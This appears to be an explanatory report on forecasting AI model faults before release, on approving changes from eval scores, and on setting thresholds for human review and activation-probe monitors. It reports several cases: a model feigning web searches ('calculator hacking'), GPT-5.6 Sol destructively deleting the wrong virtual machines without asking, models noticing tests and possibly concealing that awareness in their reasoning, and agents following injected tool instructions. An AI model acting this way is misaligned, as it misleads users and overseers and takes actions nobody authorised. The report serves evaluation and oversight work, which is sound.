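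### A release limit of 10 per 100,000

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. If OpenAI had required a forecast below 10 cases per 100,000 replies before accepting a model, GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 1.7, but its actual rate was 35.2, more than three times the limit. If OpenAI had instead used the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast, GPT-5.4 would have correctly failed.

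The forecast missed by too much for chance to explain, so the simulation wasn't reproducing the behaviour. In 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, while a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70.

The same limit gives the wrong answer for three of the 20 faults. It passes calculator hacking and sexual content involving minors, whose rates turned out to be above 10, and fails claims of background work, whose rate turned out to be below 10. A gate based on the previous rates also gets three wrong, but only one is a false pass.

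A safety margin doesn't solve the problem. If OpenAI allowed for fivefold errors, a forecast would have to be below 2 to pass, and only the forecasts for extremism and calculator hacking would be. With a tenfold margin, none would pass, so the gate would block every release.

A better approach is to check the simulation separately for each fault. Before the release, the company can run its current model on that model's past conversations and compare the simulated rate of each fault with the known rate. If a fault occurs at a rate of 11 per 100,000 in real use but 2 per 100,000 in the simulation, the company shouldn't rely on the forecast for that fault. It should also compare the simulated rates of the new and old models, because some simulation errors affect both and cancel out. Neither step helps if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in real use for reasons that don't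 apply to the old model.

A canary release reduces some of that risk. GPT-5.4 would have produced about 11 cases of calculator hacking in its first 30,000 replies, while a model at the limit would have produced 3. Staff scoring those replies with the frozen judge would probably have noticed the excess before the model reached everyone.

Smaller organisations can run the same kind of forecast, but they have fewer conversations. An operator needs about 235,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault's rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Detecting a rise from 100 to 200 per 100,000 takes about 23,500 replies from each model. A bank with 20,000 conversations a month can therefore forecast changes only in faults that affect about one reply in a thousand or more.

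### Harms and users that the forecasts leave out

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, 200,000 replies without a fault are compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 per 100,000. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. On a service with a billion conversations a month, it would happen about 100 times a month. Tests designed to provoke rare harms are therefore still necessary.

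Williams and colleagues based the ChatGPT forecasts only on conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API, Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. A bank whose analysts upload company filings through a business account therefore can't assume that the forecast rates apply to that work.

Each simulation stops after one reply, and the earlier answers come from the old model, so a habit that the new model develops over an hour-long conversation may not appear. Emotional reliance, where a model encourages a user to depend on it, seems a likely example. Its forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was a third of the actual rate. However, in the researchers' early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. The method also can't reveal problems that arise only in the live service,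 such as Anthropic's routing error.

The evidence that the audit can find unlisted faults is limited. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the most common form of misaligned behaviour in the study and so one of the easiest to find. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues concluded that any new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred at a rate below 2.9 per 100,000. This assumes that the audit detects every fault that appears at least ten times.

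### Whether the model recognises the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of runs from conventional test sets. Many of the conventional runs were easy to identify because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called solution.py.

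The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for references to how someone might grade or monitor it. They found them in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and up to 76% of runs from the conventional tests. These results are encouraging, but they come from GPT-5.2 answering its own users, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, the new model has to continue a conversation that another model began, and the difference in style might be a clue that it is being tested.

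### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. People had agreed to share these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of the conversations.

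For three of these models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a fault in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with tools and long tasks as for other faults. Tools and long tasks are rare in WildChat, whose chats are old and mostly short. WildChat is therefore a reasonable source for a rough check of a chatbot but a poor one for an agent.

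An outsider can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four AI companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the responses. Their ranking of the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, nearly matched Petri's. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order from a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

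A bank can replay its analysts' stored requests on a provider's new model version before switching, so it doesn't need WildChat for its own decisions. Its sample will be smaller than OpenAI's but will come from its own users.

### How OpenAI has used the forecasts

OpenAI reports that deployment simulation has exposed blind spots in its other tests and informed safety measures and release decisions. Its announcement doesn't name a release that the company delayed or changed as a result. The system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, give a better idea of how much the forecasts influence the company's decisions.

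OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts but called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would invent facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal details was causing false alarms and promised to investigate. That may well be right, but a forecast can't work as a gate if the company can set aside an unwelcome result before it finishes checking the explanation.

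By July, OpenAI had more confidence in the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared simulations of the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with simulations of GPT-5.5, and forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 50 to 70 cases per 100,000 replies. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar. It didn't state what rate would have failed, so readers can't tell whether it applied a fixed limit or decided after seeing the number.

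The same simulations showed no calculator hacking. The earlier version had underestimated this fault 21-fold, so the zero is reassuring only if the revised simulation reproduces the fault's known rate in GPT-5.5. Across the deceptive behaviours, simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and several differences were too large to be chance. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the old version and running it again after the release.

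The simulation of Codex gave a clearer warning, forecasting that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI released the model, noting that such actions were still rare, and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

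The forecast for the next major model was favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI listed the result among the most important facts about the launch. However, the card's sections on model safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations and do not compare the July forecasts with what happened.

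Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test more often, in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. Astra had only 39 fewer flags than Sol, so better behaviour in a small share of those roughly 5,200 test-aware Astra runs could account for the difference. OpenAI tested this by leaving out every task where either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. But OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, so it may have recognised some tests without mentioning them.

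## When test scores alone can approve a release

OpenAI's forecasts estimate how often a new model will commit a fault, but not whether users will be better off with it. Companies usually measure that with an A/B test, which takes days or weeks and exposes customers to versions that may be worse. Offline evals don't involve customers, so many teams would like to release a change as soon as its eval score rises.

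*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (October 2026), by Spotify product manager Mårten Schultzberg, gives a rule for deciding when test scores from evals are enough to approve a release. The rule uses a company's past launches to predict a new change's effect on users from its effect on the eval. The company then ships the change, drops it, or runs an A/B test if the prediction is too uncertain. The rule is useful for showing how large an eval gain must be to count as good evidence about users. But it needs more comparable launches than most companies have, and it approved no changes in the one real dataset Schultzberg tried.

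### Why a judge that agrees with people is not enough

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. In the eval, an LLM judge decides whether each reply in a sample resolves the customer's ticket correctly under company policy. The outcome for users is the share of problems solved without a transfer to a person or a second contact within seven days.

Teams usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same replies. High agreement shows that the judge can identify correct replies, but not that increasing the share of correct replies will solve more customers' problems. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent quote the relevant policy in full. The judge and the human reviewers may agree that more replies are correct, while customers find the new replies hard to follow and ask to speak to a person as often as before.

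Medical researchers have the same difficulty with drug trials. A blood marker can track survival across patients even if a drug that improves the marker doesn't extend anyone's life. To rely on the marker, researchers need a set of past trials in which drugs with larger effects on the marker also had larger effects on survival. Statisticians call this relationship trial-level surrogacy, and Schultzberg applies it to software by treating each launch as a trial.

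### From a launch log to a threshold

The example company has a log of 200 past changes. For each change, it measured the effect on the eval score and, in an A/B test, the effect on the resolution rate, both in percentage points. Both measurements are noisy because the eval has a limited number of tasks and the A/B test has a limited number of users. The standard error is 1 point for the eval and 0.3 points for the A/B test.

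This noise makes the relationship between eval effects and user effects look weaker than it is. R² measures the strength of that relationship as the share of the variation in user effects that a straight-line prediction from eval effects accounts for. In the example, the true R² is 0.6. The true eval effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1² = 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. The true user effects have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds 0.3² = 0.09, so only half of the observed variance is real. The R² calculated from the log is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team that didn't correct for the noise might abandon a useful eval.

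To correct for noise, the team subtracts the noise variance from each observed variance, which gives 5 − 1 = 4 for the eval and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 for users. The covariance, which measures how far the two effects rise and fall together, needs no correction if errors in the eval are unrelated to errors in the A/B test. The covariance here is 0.465, so the corrected calculation, 0.465² / (4 × 0.09), recovers the true R² of 0.6.

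The team can now predict the user effect of a new change from its measured eval gain, x. If the true effects and the errors all follow normal distributions, the user effect given x is also normal, with mean m(x) and variance v:

m(x) = μ_Y + (C / A)(x − μ_S)

v = V_Y − C² / A

Here μ_S = 0.5 and μ_Y = 0.05 are the average effects of past changes on the eval and on users, C = 0.465 is the covariance between the two effects, and V_Y = 0.09 is the variance of the true user effects. A = 5 is the variance of measured eval effects, including the noise in the new measurement. Each extra point on the eval therefore adds C / A = 0.093 points to the predicted resolution rate. The actual effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of √v = 0.216 points.

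Finally, the team chooses the highest acceptable risk that a shipped change fails to help users, in this case 10%. A normal variable has a 10% chance of falling more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so the predicted gain must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.28 points. Solving for x gives the shipping threshold:

s* = μ_S + (1.28√v − μ_Y) × A / C = 2.94

Replacing 1.28 with −1.28 gives the lower threshold of −3.02, below which a change has at most a 10% chance of helping.

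| Measured eval gain | Predicted change in resolution rate | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Kill |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

In this example, the rule ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to an A/B test. Of the shipped changes, 4.9% fail to help. This is below the 10% limit because most shipped changes comfortably exceed the threshold. Without screening, 43% of changes would fail to help.

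A team that fitted a line directly to the noisy log would get the same slope, since the old and new evals are equally noisy. But it would mistake the noise in past A/B tests for real uncertainty about users, so it would set its threshold at about 5.1 points and ship 2% of changes instead of 14%.

The stronger the relationship, the more A/B tests the rule can replace. With an R² of 0.3, the rule decides only 3% of cases without an A/B test. Even with an R² of 0.9, 57% of cases need one, because many changes have effects too close to zero for the rule to decide.

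The precision of the new eval also matters, and data from more past launches can't make up for a noisy eval. Halving its standard error to 0.5 points lowers the shipping threshold to 2.36, while doubling it to 2 points raises the threshold to 5.18. If about 63% of replies pass and the team draws a separate sample of tasks for each version, a standard error of 1 point requires roughly 4,700 tasks per version.

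The rule limits the chance of harm but not its size, and it covers only one outcome. For example, an agent might resolve more tickets by promising refunds that the company's rules forbid. A bank would still need separate release checks for the conditions that must always hold.

### A judge that is harsher on the new version

Running more tasks reduces random noise in the eval but doesn't remove a judge's bias. The example judge passes 90% of correct replies and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If it is equally accurate on both versions, it shrinks every eval effect to 85% of its true size. This shrinkage is harmless as long as the same judge scored the past launches, because the threshold shrinks too.

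The result is very different if the judge is slightly worse at recognising correct replies from the new version, perhaps because of their style. Suppose it passes 87% of them instead of 90%. With 10,000 replies from each version, the counts would be:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Wrong replies that the judge passes | 185 | 175 |
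| All replies that the judge passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The new version is 2.0 points better, but the eval shows a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test would just make the wrong figure more precise. If the team knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the measured loss could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

One possible cause is that language models tend to favour their own text, so replacing the agent's model may also change how leniently the judge scores the agent's replies. To check, the team needs human labels on replies from both versions. A team that validated its judge only once has labels for the old version alone, so it can't detect the change.

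Running the judge again doesn't help either, because a biased judge can be very consistent. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) repeatedly ran four judges on text from two human-resources applications, and their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But on some rules that required counting words, their reasons matched in only about 19% of runs.

### How a working gate hides its own decay

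Once the team adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94, so its new data on users come only from those changes. Suppose the engineers gradually learn which changes the judge scores highly and start producing ones with large eval gains that don't help customers. These changes go straight to release, so the team never measures the harm. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests can't rule this out, since any failure rate among shipped changes, from 0 to 100%, could produce the same data.

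The risk is greatest when a team optimises for the same measure that it uses for approval, as OpenAI did with user ratings before it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

Schultzberg proposes to remedy this by auditing a random share of the approved changes, running an A/B test alongside the release. The choice has to be random because if engineers picked the changes they had doubts about, the results wouldn't represent the rest. In the example, audited changes are expected to raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. If the results are persistently worse than predicted, the team suspends the rule and goes back to testing every change.

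Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period, each point of true eval gain beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users by 0.08 points. Without audits, the company kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help, three times the promised limit. Monitoring only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of approved changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods after it began, and harmful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run.

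The company could instead have used the audit results to update the rule and kept shipping. In the simulation, this led to 31 harmful releases per run, and 36% of shipped changes failed to help. Recalculating the threshold couldn't bring the risk back within the 10% limit, because after the seventh period even the highest eval scores carried a risk of at least 21%.

Auditing at this rate reduces the number of A/B tests the rule saves. Of 150 changes, the rule would approve about 21 and reject 9. With 8 of the approved changes under audit, only about 22 would avoid an A/B test altogether. The main benefit is then speed, since an audit doesn't delay the release. A small team that considers 15 changes per quarter might also wait more than eight years for a warning, because it would run fewer than one audit per quarter and detection took roughly 27 audits in the simulation.

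### Comparable changes and other assumptions

The derivation treats the averages, variances and covariance as known, but a team has to estimate them from its log. Schultzberg simulated this estimation with a risk limit of 5%. With logs of 200 past launches, an average of 3.0% of shipped changes failed to help, but 13% of the logs produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 100 launches, 20% of the logs did, and in the worst case 16.8% of shipped changes failed to help. A team has only one log and can't tell whether the rule it produces exceeds the limit.

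The strongest assumption is that the new change is comparable to those in the log. Schultzberg simulated a company that changes its prompts and sometimes replaces its model. The eval predicted user effects well for prompt changes (R² = 0.72) but hardly at all for new models (0.02). Combining both kinds of change gave an R² of 0.27, which was wrong for both. With a 5% risk limit, a rule based on the combined data shipped 9.8% of new models, and 10.6% of those shipped failed to help. A rule based only on past model replacements would have required an eval gain of 13.5 points and sent every new model to an A/B test.

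Combining groups of changes can create a relationship that doesn't exist within either group. If one group tends to do badly on both the eval and user outcomes, and another tends to do well on both, the eval may appear to predict user effects even though it can't distinguish good changes from bad ones within either group. In Schultzberg's example, two groups with an R² of 0 have a combined R² of 0.81. A team should therefore define its groups before looking at the results. It will have no suitable log for a new kind of change, and Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that past data can never prove the relationship holds for an untested treatment.

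Schultzberg also tested what happens when other assumptions fail, using logs of 200 launches and a risk limit of 10%.

| What differs from the assumptions | True R² | Estimated R² | Shipped changes that don't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5.2% |
| Extreme effects are more common than in a normal distribution | 0.60 | 0.61 | 6.0% |
| The team understates its standard errors by 20% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
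| Errors in the eval and the A/B test have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 11.6% |
| One change in five follows a different, weaker relationship | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26.2% |

The last case is the most dangerous because the estimated R² is about right, so the team can't use it to detect the problem. The change may not belong to any identified group, so checking prompts and models separately may not reveal it. Correlated errors are easier to avoid. They can arise if the judge scores the same customer sessions that the A/B test measures, so the team should run the eval on separate data.

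Companies often run an A/B test only after a change has passed an informal eval, so many launch logs also contain a narrower range of eval effects than the team produced. Subtracting the full noise variance can then remove more variation than the log contains, and the standard repair for that can produce an R² of 1. A team can correct for this only if it knows what the earlier filter was.

In a follow-up for Spotify's engineering blog, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (November 2026), Schultzberg calls the assumptions strong, hard to verify and liable to change over time.

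### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, Schultzberg analyzed one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests.

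Both measurements were fairly precise, since about 93% of the observed variance in eval effects and 74% of the variance in clicks was real rather than noise. Even so, the corrected R² was only 0.023. With a 10% risk limit, the rule required a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so every headline went to an A/B test.

Approving no headlines was the right response to a poor eval, but this was an easy test of the rule. A headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. Schultzberg had set aside half of the click data to check approved headlines, but never used it because there were none. The evidence that the rule approves good changes therefore comes entirely from simulations.

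### Evidence from Nubank and Meta

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compare eval results with customer satisfaction for live support agents at the digital bank Nubank. They measured satisfaction by asking customers after a conversation whether they would recommend the service, then subtracting the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters. Across 11 versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, versions with lower failure rates on the evals tended to have higher satisfaction scores. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original and satisfaction scores 37 points higher. A version with almost no improvement on the evals also showed almost no improvement in satisfaction.

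Gupta and colleagues conclude that eval gains reliably predict results in production. Eleven versions are too few to establish that, and the log omits versions the researchers had already rejected as unpromising based on the evals. The versions also differed greatly. The original could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could track and reissue cards. Predicting that such additions will help is easier than predicting the effect of rewording a prompt.

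Nubank's results also show why a team shouldn't apply the relationship between failure rate and satisfaction in one product to another. The card agent's satisfaction rose 1.5 to 1.9 points for each one-point drop in its failure rate. For an agent handling overdue debts, satisfaction rose 40 points while the failure rate fell only 3.5 points, or about 11 points of satisfaction for each one-point drop.

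Nubank has since added simulated customers to its tests, but it still uses A/B tests before full release. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared judge scores from simulated and real conversations for four versions of the card agent. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. A random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. Like OpenAI's comparison, this one used only judge scores, so it couldn't show whether they predicted customer outcomes.

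The simulation was still useful for choosing what to test. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of open-weight models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose one, worked further on its prompt, and ran an A/B test. It raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

The largest comparison comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether someone would return to a chat assistant within six hours. They used a formula to combine its score with other information, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They then applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments that measured engagement over seven days.

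| Comparisons | Score | Clear predictions | A/B test agreed | A/B test showed the opposite | A/B test was inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same tier (78) | Combined | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |

A company that had shipped model upgrades on the classifier's score alone would have been wrong almost every time. The combined score corrected this mainly because it included the tier. Within a tier, where most prompt changes fall, the combined score did little better than the classifier. None of its within-tier predictions was clearly wrong, but the A/B test was inconclusive for 40% of them, and some of those changes may have had no benefit. The 113 comparisons are not independent because many share an experiment or a control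 group.

Li and colleagues recommend using the score to choose candidates for an A/B test, with a person reviewing the selection, and advise against using it to launch anything automatically. They add that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, since someone may come back within six hours because the first answer didn't help.

Spotify also uses evals to screen changes before A/B tests, not to replace the tests. According to *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with a successful change that it ships, so screening out weak candidates could save a lot of time. Screening is also more realistic than replacing A/B tests for a bank with 20,000 conversations a month. If about 60% of its customers' problems are resolved, measuring a change with the example's standard error of 0.3 points would take about 107,000 conversations, or more than five months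 of traffic. Collecting 200 such results one after another would take almost 90 years.

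## Setting the point at which a case goes to a person

Release tests miss some faults that later appear in live use. A bank with 20,000 conversations a month may handle 100,000 requests, too many for its staff to check every answer before someone acts on it. The bank can have a monitor score each answer for signs of a fault and send any that score above a threshold to a person. The right threshold depends on how common faults are, how many cases the staff can review and how much harm a missed fault does.

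### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose 0.5% of the 100,000 answers are faulty, and the monitor flags 90% of the faulty answers and 2% of the sound ones. It catches 450 of the 500 faults but also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 sound answers, so only 18% of its 2,440 alarms are correct. That percentage depends heavily on how common faults are.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Faults flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Faults missed |
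|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% | 500 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% | 50 |
| 0.05% | 45 | 1,999 | 2% | 5 |

On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound answers, 98% of this monitor's alarms would be right, so a bank can't predict its reviewers' workload from such a test without knowing its own fault rate. Even if only 18% of alarms are right, that may be good enough, since a reviewer who picked answers at random would find a fault in only one of every 200.

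### Review capacity and the cost of a miss

Lowering the threshold catches more faults, but each additional one takes more reviews to find. Here are three possible thresholds for the monitor when 0.5% of answers are faulty.

| Threshold | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Alarms | Faults missed | Extra reviews per extra fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 499 | 200 | – |
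| Middle | 90% | 2% | 2,440 | 50 | 13 |
| Low | 97% | 10% | 10,435 | 15 | 228 |

If a review costs $5, moving from the high threshold to the middle one costs about $65 per extra fault caught, and moving from the middle to the low one costs about $1,140. The middle threshold is therefore the cheapest of the three if a miss costs $500, and the low threshold is the cheapest if a miss costs $5,000. More generally, a review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, which is 1% for costs of $5 and $500. This rule holds if the score is an accurate probability and the reviewer will recognise the fault.

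*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses costs to set thresholds for content moderation, valuing a review at 64% of the cost of a miss. On a test set with 150 errors, the paper reports a cost of $38 for GPT-4o-mini with a trained monitor, compared with $127 for trusting every answer. But its formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, both by removing the error from the misses and by subtracting its cost. If 150 misses cost $127, a review costs about 54 cents, so the 148 cases sent for review would cost about $80, more than the reported total of $38. A bank that copied the formula would escalate more cases than its costs justify.

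The bank may not have enough reviewers to use the cheapest threshold. If its staff can review only 1,000 cases a month, it has to use the high threshold, which misses 200 faults. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes setting limits on both errors and reviews in advance. If no threshold meets both limits, the system doesn't qualify to work unattended, and the operator may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The bank would then have to hire reviewers, improve the monitor or give the system less to do.

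Sending reviewers more cases than they can handle may even reduce the number of faults they catch. Suppose, for illustration, that they recognise 95% of flagged faults at the high threshold but only 60% when rushing through the middle threshold's alarms. They would then catch 285 faults at the high threshold and 270 at the middle one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a fixed number of cases and then gets worse, but it didn't test people. A bank can measure the effect by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

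Two systems with nearly the same accuracy may need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a 76% reliability target with human help, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. The escalation rule evidently identified Sonnet 5's errors better than GPT-5.4's.

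When there are too many cases to review, staff usually start with the riskiest. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that staff should also consider which errors they can fix. In a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, reviewers could check 144. Almost all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by a mix of risk, severity and ease of repair. But the risk ranking selected about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the mixed ranking.

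However, the mixed ranking sent reviewers none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, and the errors it missed were more severe on average. The test gave no credit for blocking an answer that a reviewer couldn't repair. A bank that can withhold a misleading message from a client should count that as a success, which weakens the case for favouring answers that are easy to repair.

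Reviewing only flagged cases doesn't reveal how many faults the monitor misses. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system that screens content for low quality, sets its threshold from a target miss rate, and checks a sample of the items it passes. In the bank's example, the 97,560 unflagged answers contain 50 faults, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them 86% of the time. Sampling would therefore reveal a complete failure of the monitor much sooner than a small decline in its performance.

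### What a score needs before it can raise alarms

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It can score an agent's next action before the agent takes it, with little extra computation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined when such a score is good enough to raise alarms, and found that none of the four settings tested met the requirements.

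Researchers usually judge probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag half the traffic, so it doesn't show how many faults a monitor catches when only 5% of sound cases may raise an alarm. Gao therefore requires an operator to state eight things. The examples are for a bank's payment agent.

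| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict | A payment without a sanctions check |
| Observability | Other information available at that moment | The conversation and tool results so far |
| Identity | Which records belong to the same case and must stay out of separate data sets | All records of one payment request |
| Timing | When the monitor produces its score | Before the payment call |
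| Unit | What counts as one case for the alarm limit | A whole payment task |
| Comparator | A rival monitor without access to activations | A text classifier |
| Calibration | Independent cases and a rule for setting the threshold | 100 past tasks without the fault |
| Cost | The burden of running the monitor and acting on alarms | Review time and delayed payments |

It matters whether false alarms are measured per step or per task, because they accumulate over a task. If each step of a sound task has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, a task with ten independent steps has a 40% chance of raising at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A bank that tested only single steps could expect one in 20 of these tasks to reach a reviewer, when the actual figure would be about eight in 20.

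An operator needs at least 59 independent sound cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is under 5%, or 29 for a rate under 10%. These minimums assume the strictest usable threshold, which is the highest score among the sound cases. None of those cases then raises an alarm, so the bound for test runs without a failure applies. With more cases, the operator can choose a lower threshold and catch more faults.

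Gao's first two settings used existing data on high-stakes user messages and on whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The other two were new tests of agents. In AgentDojo, the monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether an agent using a customer-management website would fail its task. The table shows results for a monitor that combined activations with the visible text.

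| Setting | AUROC | Sound calibration cases | 5% limit: caught / false alarms | 10% limit: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 69 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 100 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had too few sound calibration cases for either limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Recording this as a false-alarm rate of zero would make the monitor look perfect when it was switched off.

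AgentDojo had enough calibration cases, but a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 20%. The version that used activations alone had a rate of 18.7%, and Gao calculates that a rate at least that high would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time. The test cases must therefore have differed from the calibration cases. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. A bank should check each line of business separately, because one team may receive most of the false alarms.

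Another AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while each case combined ten attempts at the same task. When Gao regrouped the scores with one attempt per case and recalibrated, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases, compared with 2 of 38 before. These numbers are small, but they show why a bank whose agent attempts each task once can't use a threshold set for ten attempts.

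A probe with a higher AUROC can even be a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% limit, where the share of refusals caught fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

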